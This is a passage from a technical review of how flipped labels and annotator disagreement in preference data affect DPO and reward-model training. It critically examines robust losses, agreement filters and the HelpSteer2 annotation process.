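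Gao and colleagues also compared random flips with two kinds of error that fall mostly on pairs with similar scores. At equal error rates, the damage did not differ significantly, although one would expect choosing the slightly worse of two similar responses to do less harm. The kind of error did affect whether it helped to keep only pairs with a wide score gap. When errors clustered on close pairs, this filter improved the policy at every error rate, even though it discarded over half the data. It did not help with random flips, which are just as likely on pairs with a wide gap. A real score-gap filter would do worse, because the researchers measured the gaps with the same reward model that defined the correct labels. An annotator agreement filter would catch random flips, since it compares repeated labels.

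Other teams flipped labels in existing datasets. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH), and separately on 20,000 from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy's response was more helpful than a reference response. Liang and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 compared responses from policies trained on two dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, with those of an older OpenAI model. It compared summaries from policies trained on TL;DR with the preferred summaries in that dataset. The table gives win rates for ordinary DPO, with the Llama-3.2 rows from the Nishimori experiments and the rest from Liang's.

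| Policy | Training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Points lost at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Anthropic HH | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | UltraFeedback | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 7.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 | 13.4 |
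| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | TL;DR | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 | 21.6 |

Each Llama-3.2 figure is a mean over ten random seeds, with standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.5 points. The seeds varied only the sampling of responses from a trained policy, not the training itself, so the true uncertainty is larger.

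Reward models also seem to tolerate flipped labels well. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in each of their four datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs. As more labels were flipped, their predictions drifted towards 50% but mostly stayed on the correct side, as the formula for p̃ suggests.

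These percentages overstate how well the reward models held up, because random guessing is right half the time. If a reward model peaked at 70% accuracy, guessing would retain 71% of that peak. A model that retained 78.9% would be right on only 55% of pairs and would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The lowest figure came from Llama-2-7B on Anthropic HH, and 13 of the other 15 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy.

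### Why the damage varies so much

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by 4.9 points in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment and by nearly 22 in Gao and colleagues'. Part of the reason is that the models were compared with different opponents. Gao and colleagues used the model before preference training as the opponent, so a 50% win rate means that training achieved nothing, and wrong labels could remove the whole measured benefit. Nishimori and colleagues used fixed reference responses and give no win rate for the model before DPO. That model had already learned to follow instructions, so it may have won most comparisons on Anthropic HH without any preference training. The 4.9 points lost could be a small part of what DPO added or nearly all of it.

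The number of passes over the data also matters, because a model that sees a wrong label several times can memorise it. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the DPO-trained Mistral-7B in Liang's experiments won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass and 48.6% after three. With no added flips, a second pass raised the DPO-trained Llama-2-7B's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. The Llama-3.2 policies were trained for only one pass. By contrast, the Nishimori team trained a small image model for 100 passes on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to predict which digit was larger. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced its accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3%.

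The table's row for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback also mixes two training set-ups. The 90.6% comes from a published model, Zephyr-7B-β, while Liang and colleagues trained the policies with added flips themselves. Some of the 7.9-point loss may therefore come from differences between the two teams' training.

The column headed "no added flips" is not a column of clean data either. If a share e₀ of labels is already wrong and researchers flip a random share f, some flips correct existing errors, and the signal shrinks by both factors in turn:

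$$1 - 2e_{\text{total}} = (1-2e_0)(1-2f)$$

If 16% of the labels are already wrong (e₀ = 0.16), flipping 40% of all labels at random (f = 0.4) raises the total error rate to 43%. The effective size of a 20,000-pair dataset then falls from about 9,250 pairs to 370. Only the Gao experiments start from zero error.

Nobody knows e₀ for the public datasets, and disagreement is a poor guide to it. Gao and colleagues put the share of noisy preferences in commonly used data at 20–40%, counting mismatches with references such as expert judgements. This overstates the error rate if the references also contain mistakes, just as annotators in the slip dataset disagree on 27% of pairs although each is wrong on only 16%. Shen and colleagues tried to infer how many labels were already wrong from training behaviour. As they flipped more labels, reward-model predictions for Anthropic HH approached 50% sooner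 than those for some other datasets, which they suggest is because HH's labels contained more errors to begin with. But they also found that HH's response pairs are much more alike than UltraFeedback's, and similar pairs would produce less confident predictions even with perfect labels.

If existing errors are random, a team can roughly estimate what it would gain by correcting them, which flip experiments don't test because they add errors. Correcting every error in a dataset with 16% errors multiplies its effective size by 2.2, slightly more than doubling it. Shen and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues' estimate that doubling their summarization data raised reward-model accuracy by 1.1%. In Shen and colleagues' own tests, the dataset that benefited most from doubling gained 2.4–4.7%, depending on the model. Perfect labels would then raise accuracy by somewhere between one and five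 percentage points, measured against held-out labels that also contain errors.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Changing the loss function is cheaper than relabelling. Write L(w,l) for the DPO loss when the label says that w beat l, and L(l,w) for the loss if the label were reversed. The simplest change is label smoothing, or conservative DPO (cDPO), which mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-e)\,L(w,l) + e\,L(l,w)$$

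The policy no longer gains from becoming more than 1 − e confident in any label, so it has less reason to memorise wrong ones. But smoothing also weakens preferences that flips have already weakened. Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed loss to undo the flips:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

Averaging this loss over the two possible labels, right with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e, cancels the terms for the wrong order and leaves exactly the loss on the right label. The correction requires knowing e. Dividing by 1 − 2e also raises the weight of every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and at e = 0.4 the correction adds 2 to weights that lie between 0 and 1 in ordinary DPO. The updates point the right way on average but are much noisier, and a robust loss can't restore information that the flipped labels removed.

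A symmetric loss avoids having to know e. Let z be the margin by which the policy favours the labelled winner, and choose a loss for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant K. The average loss under flips is then

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

which has its minimum in the same place whatever e is, provided that e is below one half. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + eᶻ), where e is the base of natural logarithms, has this property. Its updates are largest when the policy is undecided and fade when the policy strongly contradicts the label. DPO, as section 1 explained, gives such labels the most weight. The price of a symmetric loss is that it may also ignore a correct label that the policy most needs to learn from.

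Results for rDPO are mixed. In the paper that introduced it, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to determine the correct labels. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83, while rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. These conditions were close to ideal for rDPO, since the flips were random and the researchers knew their rate. In the Liang experiments, rDPO beat ordinary DPO in all six comparisons at 40% flips, by 0.5 to 10.8 points, but lost all six when no flips were added. In the Nishimori experiments, rDPO did no better than DPO at 40% flips, even with the true flip rate supplied. That result is hard to interpret because the appendix gives the rDPO formula with the wrong sign, which would make it a rescaled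 cDPO, and also swaps the two weights in cDPO. These may be misprints, since cDPO as printed would train the policy to prefer the rejected responses, yet its win rates were close to DPO's.

The sigmoid loss did better. At 40% flips, it reached 82.1% on Anthropic HH, recovering about half of what DPO had lost, and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, slightly above DPO's 60.3% with no added flips. Without added flips, it also beat DPO by 1.3 points on Anthropic HH and 3.0 on UltraFeedback. Existing errors in the labels could explain that advantage, but so could the training settings, because Nishimori and colleagues used the same β and learning rate for every loss instead of tuning them for each one.

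Liang's full method, ROPO, combines a sigmoid-type loss with a small share of the DPO loss. It also discards the pairs with the highest loss and replaces them with new comparisons in which an original response beats one from the policy. For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, an ablation separates the contributions:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
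| Robust loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Robust loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Full method | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method, but with 40% of labels flipped, the loss function adds 3.7 points and filtering adds a further 1.7. The loss function alone undoes nearly half of the damage that the flips do to DPO, without removing any pairs or collecting new labels. On TL;DR, the full method beats DPO by 16 points or more even with no added flips. Liang and colleagues infer that the original labels contain many errors, though the new comparisons and extra training may account for much of the gap.

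All these corrections rely on errors being unrelated to what the responses contain. Nishimori and colleagues argue that symmetric losses also handle one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model. This is true if the favoured side is a position on the screen, because swapping the responses evens out the errors, but not if the favoured side has a recognisable style. Suppose careful annotators would choose GPT-4's response on 40% of a set of similar prompts, and biased annotators record 45% of its losses as wins but never record its wins as losses. GPT-4 then wins 67% of the recorded comparisons, and no loss function can recover the correct majority from those labels alone.

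Robust losses can also erase real differences of opinion. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, Liang and colleagues prove that the symmetric part of their loss leads to a policy that favours the first response with certainty, as though the 40% had mislabelled the pair. They keep some of the DPO loss partly because it preserves softer preferences.

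## Experiments that train on the pairs people agreed on

Flipping labels at random simulates annotator mistakes, whereas an agreement filter removes every disputed pair, whether or not anyone made a mistake. Testing such a filter requires several human labels per pair, which most preference datasets lack, so few researchers have done it. One study used summaries of Reddit posts, and another used chatbot answers to prompts about gender. In both, the training set with the highest agreement did not produce the best models overall. But the first study's results depend heavily on the measure used, and in the second the high-agreement set was much smaller than the others.

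### Summaries with high, low and mixed agreement

Gooding and Mansoor started from 64,832 judgements that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on pairs of summaries. They kept the pairs that more than one person had labelled and drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each:

- a highest-agreement set, which also favoured pairs with many labels
- a lowest-agreement set, chosen in the same way
- a spread set, which represented the range of agreement rates in the original data
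- a random set

They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other randomly drawn pairs. The equal sizes are a strength of the design because only the kind of pairs changes between sets. Filtering a fixed dataset would also change the number of pairs.

The model trained on the spread set reached the highest accuracy and improved fastest. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst, as expected, because the label on an evenly split pair is nearly random. This last result confirms that labels must reflect some agreement to be useful, but it doesn't show whether a team with ordinary data should keep only the pairs with the highest agreement.

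The accuracy results are less decisive when the highest-agreement set is compared with the spread and random sets. Gooding and Mansoor describe the high-agreement model's accuracy as strong too. At around 70% accuracy, a test on 1,267 pairs has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Each set also had only one training run, so small differences among the best three models could be due to chance.

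Gooding and Mansoor then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the reward models' scores with expert ratings from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. Experts had rated each summary for coherence (how well organised it is), consistency (whether its facts match the article), fluency (the quality of its sentences) and relevance (whether it selects the important content). Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of 0.75 means the reward model and the experts order 87.5% of pairs the same way.

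For comparison, they included ROUGE, a family of automatic scores that measure how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The table gives correlations for the most accurate version of each reward model. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

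| Trained on, or metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
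| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The spread model did best on coherence and relevance, which Gooding and Mansoor emphasise because automatic metrics measure them poorly. But the high-agreement model was far better at factual consistency, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.35. The gap was wider earlier in training, at 0.72 against 0.22. The two models tie on the average of the four criteria, and the model trained on the random set beats both.

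The paper claims that its reward models outperform all the other metrics tested on SummEval, but ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 both do better than the spread model on consistency. A team that cared most about accurate summaries would have good reason to choose the high-agreement model over the spread model, although the random set gave nearly the same result.

The random set also shows roughly how much these correlations vary by chance. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that its agreement levels were close to those of the spread set, because so few pairs in the original data had repeated labels. The models trained on these two sets should therefore have similar correlations if agreement determines what a reward model learns, but they differ by 0.34 on consistency, almost as much as the high-agreement and spread models do. On relevance, the random model is closer to the high-agreement model than to the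 spread model. The particular 2,000 pairs in a set, or chance variation in training, may therefore matter as much as agreement.

### What the policies gained

In the last step, the researchers used each reward model to train a much smaller summarization model, T5-small, with reinforcement learning. They had already trained T5-small on a filtered collection of 123,169 Reddit posts and summaries, with about 5% held out for validation. They used ROUGE to score the summaries each trained model wrote. The model trained with the spread reward model reached the highest scores on all three versions of ROUGE before it began to overfit, and the one trained with the lowest-agreement reward model scored worst. Training with the high-agreement reward model did not raise ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L.

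This is the study's most direct evidence that high agreement can hurt a policy, but it relies on ROUGE, a weak measure of summary quality. In the table above, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all track the experts' judgments less well than the high-agreement reward model does on every criterion. Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences to avoid optimising for measures like ROUGE. A policy could write better summaries in different words from the reference and gain nothing on ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L. Nobody read and compared the four policies' summaries, so the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred the summaries produced by training with the spread reward model.

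Gooding and Mansoor suggest that high-agreement pairs teach a reward model superficial features, because people agree most readily when one response is much better. They say grammatical errors are easy to label with confidence, while factual correctness is harder to label and most in need of human judgement. Their own correlations fit this explanation poorly, since the high-agreement model was the best of the four at tracking factual consistency. Perhaps most annotators notice when a summary contradicts the post.

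They also attribute the spread set's accuracy to something like a curriculum, in which a model learns from both easy and difficult examples. They don't report training on the pairs in order of difficulty, so the experiment at most supports mixing easy and difficult pairs, and doesn't test the order in which to present them.

### How strict the filter is

Agreement filters can have opposite effects depending on how many labels must match. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset contain a glaring difference, such as one ungrammatical summary, worth 3 points in the Bradley-Terry model. Every pair also contains a subtle difference, such as which details a summary includes, worth 1 point. When a pair has both, the two differences favour the same summary half the time.

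The subtle difference alone can decide a pair only if the pair has no glaring difference. The table shows what happens to pairs without a glaring difference when a team collects and filters pairs until 2,000 remain. The last column uses the effective sample size formula from section 3.

| Filter | All pairs kept | Subtle pairs among the 2,000 | Labels that favour the better summary | Worth in clean subtle pairs |
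|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, no filter | 100% | 1,000 | 73% | 214 |
| Two labels must match | 74% | 818 | 88% | 474 |
| Five labels must match | 47% | 451 | 99% | 439 |
| 22 labels must match | 18% | 6 | almost all | 6 |

A mild filter removes some subtle pairs but leaves less noisy labels on the rest, so 2,000 filtered pairs contain about twice as much information about the subtle difference as 2,000 unfiltered ones. A very strict filter removes almost all the subtle pairs, so a reward model could fit nearly the whole training set using only the glaring difference.

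Gooding and Mansoor chose their highest-agreement pairs partly for having many labels, which pushes that set towards the bottom of the table. Their spread and random sets included pairs on which annotators had disagreed. The experiment therefore compares very strict selection with little or no selection. It doesn't show how a moderate filter, such as dropping only the pairs with nearly even votes, would have performed.

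Comparing sets of equal size also ignores the cost of labels. In this example, a team would need about 21,500 labels to get 2,000 pairs on which five labels match. With one label per pair, the same number of labels would be worth about 2,300 clean subtle pairs, compared with 439 for the filtered set. Filtering makes more sense when the extra labels already exist or when training on each pair is expensive.

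Since wide-gap pairs are easy to label, Gooding and Mansoor suggest generating and labelling them automatically and asking people to judge only the difficult pairs. Agreement among the annotators would then fall even if they worked as carefully as before. Gooding and Mansoor still recommend aiming for good agreement during annotation, with room for informed disagreement, because the lowest-agreement set performed so badly.

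The study covers one task, in which annotators judged summaries written by GPT-3-style models. Current models rarely produce ungrammatical summaries, so annotators today may agree on other kinds of differences.

### Five ways to handle disagreeing raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, after excluding about a quarter of their initial recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving uniform answers. Each participant rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender, many of them provocative. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a certain kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

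Participants rated single responses instead of choosing between two. For each of five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, they answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 responses, about three per response. Ali and colleagues then turned the ratings into training pairs for DPO, with a higher-rated response as the chosen one and a lower-rated response as the rejected one.

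They prepared five versions of the toxicity data and trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version. The makers of all seven models had removed or left out safety training. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The reductions in toxicity below compare the trained models with the same models without this training, and combine the results of all seven.

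| Version of the data | Labels (partly estimated) | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating kept separately | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded to the nearest category | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Most common rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity six times as much as requiring unanimity. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative, and that majority voting and consensus filters weaken training by suppressing minority perspectives.

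A simpler explanation for the last row may be that the training set was small. The paper notes only that requiring full consensus leaves fewer examples, but its other figures allow an estimate of how many. Raters gave differing ratings to 85.3% of the responses, averaged over the five qualities. If the rate for toxicity was similar, they were unanimous on about 259 of the 1,761 responses. The training set may have been even smaller, because if both responses in a pair needed unanimous ratings, only about 2% of the possible pairs (0.147²) would have remained.

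One comparison in the table isolates the effect of size. Taking one rater's label for each response doesn't select for agreement, so the 0.096 difference in reduction between 1,761 single ratings and all 5,475 shows the rough effect of tripling the number of ratings. Extending that trend down to 259 ratings predicts the reduction for a small set chosen without regard to agreement. The prediction is −0.016, or practically no effect, if the reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, and 0.062 if it follows a power law. The unanimous set's 0.039 lies between the two.

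This is only a rough check, because two points can't determine the shape of a curve, but it shows that the unanimous set's small size is enough to explain its poor result. Training on a random set of 259 ratings would have settled whether size was the cause, but Ali and colleagues did not do this.

The middle rows all have one label per response, so size doesn't explain their order. Averaging did much better than taking the most common rating, probably because of the five-point scale. When two raters disagree, or three raters give three different answers, there is no most common rating, and the tie-break picks one of their ratings at random. Even when two of three raters agree, a randomly chosen rater has a two-thirds chance of being one of them. The majority labels were therefore mostly the same as one rater's labels, and the two versions gave similar results, 0.158 and 0.146.

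Averaging uses all the ratings and the distances between them. If two raters answer "strongly disagree" and "neutral", the average is "disagree", while the majority method breaks the tie at random. Three votes on a two-way choice can't tie, so the 53% advantage that Ali and colleagues report for preserving disagreement over majority voting shouldn't be applied to ordinary preference pairs.

Averaging the ratings achieved 95% of the reduction that came from keeping every rating, which also counts against their explanation. Averaging replaces several ratings with a single number, so a response that everybody found neutral looks the same as one that some people found toxic and others did not. A minority view can shift the average, but the training data no longer shows that anyone disagreed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using all the available ratings, whether or not the data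 preserves the disagreement.

That would also be true if every disagreement were a random mistake, as section 3 showed. A toxicity score isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, because it doesn't measure whether the trained model reflects what a minority of raters wanted. Chua and colleagues base their argument about minorities on a different claim, that when people disagree for good reasons, combining their answers into one label determines which interpretations the model can learn from. They also cite earlier work that found majority voting can under-represent some social groups. A team might keep disputed ratings for that reason even if doing so didn't affect toxicity.

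The experiment also did not score the trained models' helpfulness, even though a model that refused every request would have very low toxicity. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings against those of two experts and found 85% agreement across toxicity and emotional awareness, which is reassuring, but the check covered only 50 responses.

The trained models also answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although this was not meant to evaluate the training itself. Training on unanimous ratings lowered one 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 56.9% to 51.4%, while training on every rating raised it to 59.4%. The other six models showed no consistent pattern. Two also scored lower with unanimous ratings than with every rating, but both were already close to the 25% expected from guessing before this training. The remaining four scored 0.4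 to 1.8 points higher with unanimous ratings.

### Groups and scales with different levels of agreement

Two other experiments by Ali and colleagues vary agreement without filtering, although neither was designed to. In the first, they trained separate models on ratings from different groups of people, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. They also computed Krippendorff's alpha for each group's toxicity ratings.

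| Groups compared | Alpha | Measured outcome | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | 0.39 and 0.33 | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberal ratings |
| White and Black | 0.35 and 0.44 | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with white ratings |
| Female and male | 0.38 and 0.38 | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with female ratings |

Models trained on the ratings of the group with higher agreement did better in the first comparison and worse in the second. In the third, the groups agreed equally well, but their ratings still produced different models. The raters' opinions explain these results better than their agreement does. Conservative and Black participants had already rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did, so their ratings put less pressure on the models to change. The alphas also measure agreement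 on toxicity, while two of the outcomes measure emotional awareness. The comparisons can't rule out an effect of agreement, but any such effect was too small to outweigh the effect of the raters' opinions.

In the second experiment, the researchers reduced the same five-point ratings to three points by merging "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". Merging categories can only raise raw agreement, because it turns some near misses into exact matches and keeps the existing matches. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for the three-point ratings and 0.198 for a two-point version that also dropped the neutral ratings. The two-point result may be lower partly because that version had fewer ratings. The three-point version used all the ratings but lost information about how strongly people felt, and its models did slightly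 worse despite the higher agreement.

### Whether the same pairs stay disputed

An agreement filter works best if the pairs it removes are difficult in themselves. If disagreement depends on who labelled a pair or how the question was put, the filter removes many ordinary pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) examined this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The annotators were 33 students on a graduate computer science course, and two of them labelled each pair in two separate sessions. In one session they rated each response from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better response and said whether it was a little or much better.

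Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. Removing the ambiguous items, which made up 10–13% of the data, raised weighted kappa from 0.48 to 0.70 for the ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for the preferences. They describe the result as a high-quality dataset but did not train a model on it.

But removing the largest disagreements from a set of labels always raises agreement among the rest. In the slip dataset from section 2, a filter that requires two matching labels produces 100% agreement, yet two new annotators labelling the surviving pairs would agree only 73% of the time. In the coin-toss dataset, they would agree about 82% of the time. A better test of a filter is whether the remaining labels predict a judgement that was not used in the filtering.

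Dsouza and Kovatchev report something close to that test, comparing each annotator's preferences with those implied by the same person's ratings. Removing ambiguous items raised weighted kappa between the two from 0.50 to 0.56, and exact matches from 60% to 62%. The filter used labels from both sessions, so even these small gains may be slightly overstated. The remaining labels looked much more reliable by the usual measure but were only a little better at predicting the same annotators' choices in the other format.

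The two formats also produced different lists of ambiguous items. The overlap between the lists was 0.25, where 1 means identical lists. Chance alone would give at least 0.11, so some items were difficult in both formats, but most were ambiguous in only one. The amount of disagreement on an item in one format correlated only weakly (0.2) with the amount in the other. Filtering the ratings would therefore discard largely different items than filtering the preferences, even with the same annotators and responses.

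The researchers also tried to make the disputed preference pairs usable by adding the labels from the rating session. Krippendorff's alpha on those pairs rose from −0.69 to −0.11, which still indicates no agreement. They conclude that collecting extra labels for disputed pairs would have much the same effect as discarding the pairs. This understates the value of the extra labels, because the calculation still includes the two original labels, which the researchers had selected for being far apart. It would be fairer to check whether new annotators agree with each other on these pairs.

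### Giving disputed labels less weight

Teams have options besides keeping or discarding a disputed pair, and researchers in text classification tried several before RLHF became common. Gooding and Mansoor describe a system by Prabhakaran and colleagues (2012) that penalised a classifier more for errors on items with unanimous labels, so disputed items had less influence. Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the distribution of annotators' labels as well as the main label. This improved results even on part-of-speech tagging, where opinions matter less than in most labelling tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev report that Leonardelli and colleagues (2021), who studied offensive language, consider disagreement intrinsic to the task and oppose forcing annotators' judgements to agree.

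These precedents suggest that disputed items can be useful in training, but they don't show whether the same is true of preference data. Researchers can compare a classifier's labels directly with what people said, but RLHF uses a reward model's scores to train a policy that writes new text. Small errors in those scores can grow as the policy learns to exploit them.

*RE-PO* (2025) introduces a method that gives less weight to annotators it estimates to be unreliable. The paper tests it on MultiPref, whose training data includes labels from 227 people. It trains two models with ordinary DPO and with its own version of DPO, then scores them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their answers with those of a reference model. The test's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

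| Policy | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, with weighting | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.3 | 44.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.4 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 31.8 |

The weighted version gained between 2.4 and 5.1 points, and the gains persisted with another language model as the judge. The method identified a large group of reliable annotators and a smaller group whose labels it gave less weight. This is some of the best evidence for pursuing agreement, because the disagreement came from real people and the method doesn't discard the disputed pairs outright.

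The source of the gains is less certain. *RE-PO* reports similar improvements on UltraFeedback, where the method treats all the labels as coming from one annotator and so can't benefit from telling reliable annotators from unreliable ones. The method may work mainly by reducing the influence of individual labels that look wrong, as the robust losses in section 3 do. Researchers could test this by shuffling the annotators' identities in MultiPref and training again. If the gains remained, knowing which annotators agreed with the majority would have contributed little.

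## Raising agreement by changing the annotation process

A team that wants more agreement can rewrite its guidelines, hire specialists, dismiss unreliable annotators, or collect extra votes and keep only the ones that match. Most projects do several of these at once and report one agreement figure at the end. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset from Nvidia, instead reports agreement at three stages.

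Their annotators rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team changed the process, and to 0.791 after a final filter. By then the team and its vendor had thrown out about half of all the annotations.

### What each change does to the labels

Clearer guidelines remove disagreement caused by annotators interpreting the question differently. HelpSteer2, for example, had to settle whether coherence ratings should consider earlier conversation turns and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Settling such questions doesn't require discarding data, but it favors some annotators' interpretations over others.

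Sometimes a guideline creates a preference that annotators did not have. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators to compare the two HelpSteer2 responses directly and to prefer the shorter one if they were otherwise tied. Annotators who follow this rule will agree even on pairs where none of them has a preference. Like the shared length habit in section 2, the rule produces agreement based on length, but it favors shorter responses, and the team deliberately wrote it into the instructions.

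Hiring specialists can change which mistakes annotators notice. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that judge answers about images. They paid subject experts $250 an hour to check the labels. For the knowledge and mathematics questions, the researchers first paired a response that reached the right final answer with one that did not. The experts then rejected 40% of these pairs because the reasoning behind the right answer was flawed. Annotators without that expertise could have agreed on every rejected pair by checking only the final answer.

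Dismissing annotators who often disagree with the others can remove noise or a real preference, and the agreement figure does not show which. Suppose that four fifths of annotators always choose the more detailed response. If the remaining fifth choose at random, two annotators agree 82% of the time. If the remaining fifth always choose the more concise response, two annotators agree 68% of the time. Dismissing that fifth raises agreement to 100% in both cases, so the rise is larger when the team removes a real preference. HelpSteer2's vendor removed annotators it considered "untrusted" along with those who consistently had low agreement with others, so it may have removed both noise and real preferences.

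Extra votes make a majority label more accurate when errors are independent, as section 3 showed, but HelpSteer2 used them differently. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three ratings were more than two points apart. HelpSteer2 then kept the three ratings closest to each other. If five people rated a response 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4, this rule would keep only the 4s, and the dataset would show unanimous top ratings for a response that two people had given the lowest score. A majority vote would also favour the 4s, but publishing all five ratings would leave the disagreement visible.

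The final step was to drop any prompt for which the remaining helpfulness ratings of either response were more than two points apart, which removed about 10% of the samples. This filter is weaker than it sounds because, on a scale from 0 to 4, any five ratings include three that lie within two points of each other. The middle rating is always within two points of either the lowest or the highest. A response with five usable ratings could therefore fail only if the same three annotators also had to agree closely on something else, such as the other response. Otherwise, the dropped samples must have had fewer than five ratings left after quality checks.

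### How much of the rise is better labelling

Selection alone can produce a respectable kappa. Suppose every annotator ignores the responses and picks a number from 0 to 4 at random, so kappa starts at zero. The table shows how different selection rules would affect these ratings.

| Rule applied to random ratings | Responses kept | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three ratings, no selection | 100% | 0.00 |
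| Three ratings, drop if more than two points apart | 52% | 0.50 |
| Two extra ratings where the first three are more than two points apart, then keep the closest three | 100% | 0.67 |
| Five ratings for every response, keep the closest three | 100% | 0.82 |

The third row follows HelpSteer2's procedure, and its kappa of 0.67 is close to the 0.706 that the team reports before the final filter. HelpSteer2's annotators were clearly not guessing, since their initial kappa was well above zero. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so about 20% needed two extra ratings, compared with 48% if the ratings had been random. Selection therefore accounts for less of the agreement in HelpSteer2 than in the table, but the table shows that a kappa of 0.7 computed after this procedure is not evidence of careful work.

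The other attributes help separate the effect of selection from the effect of better labelling. The final filter used only helpfulness, so it should have raised agreement most on attributes that correlate with helpfulness.

| Attribute | Initial kappa | After process changes | After final filter | Gain from final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 | 1.00 |
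| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.94 |
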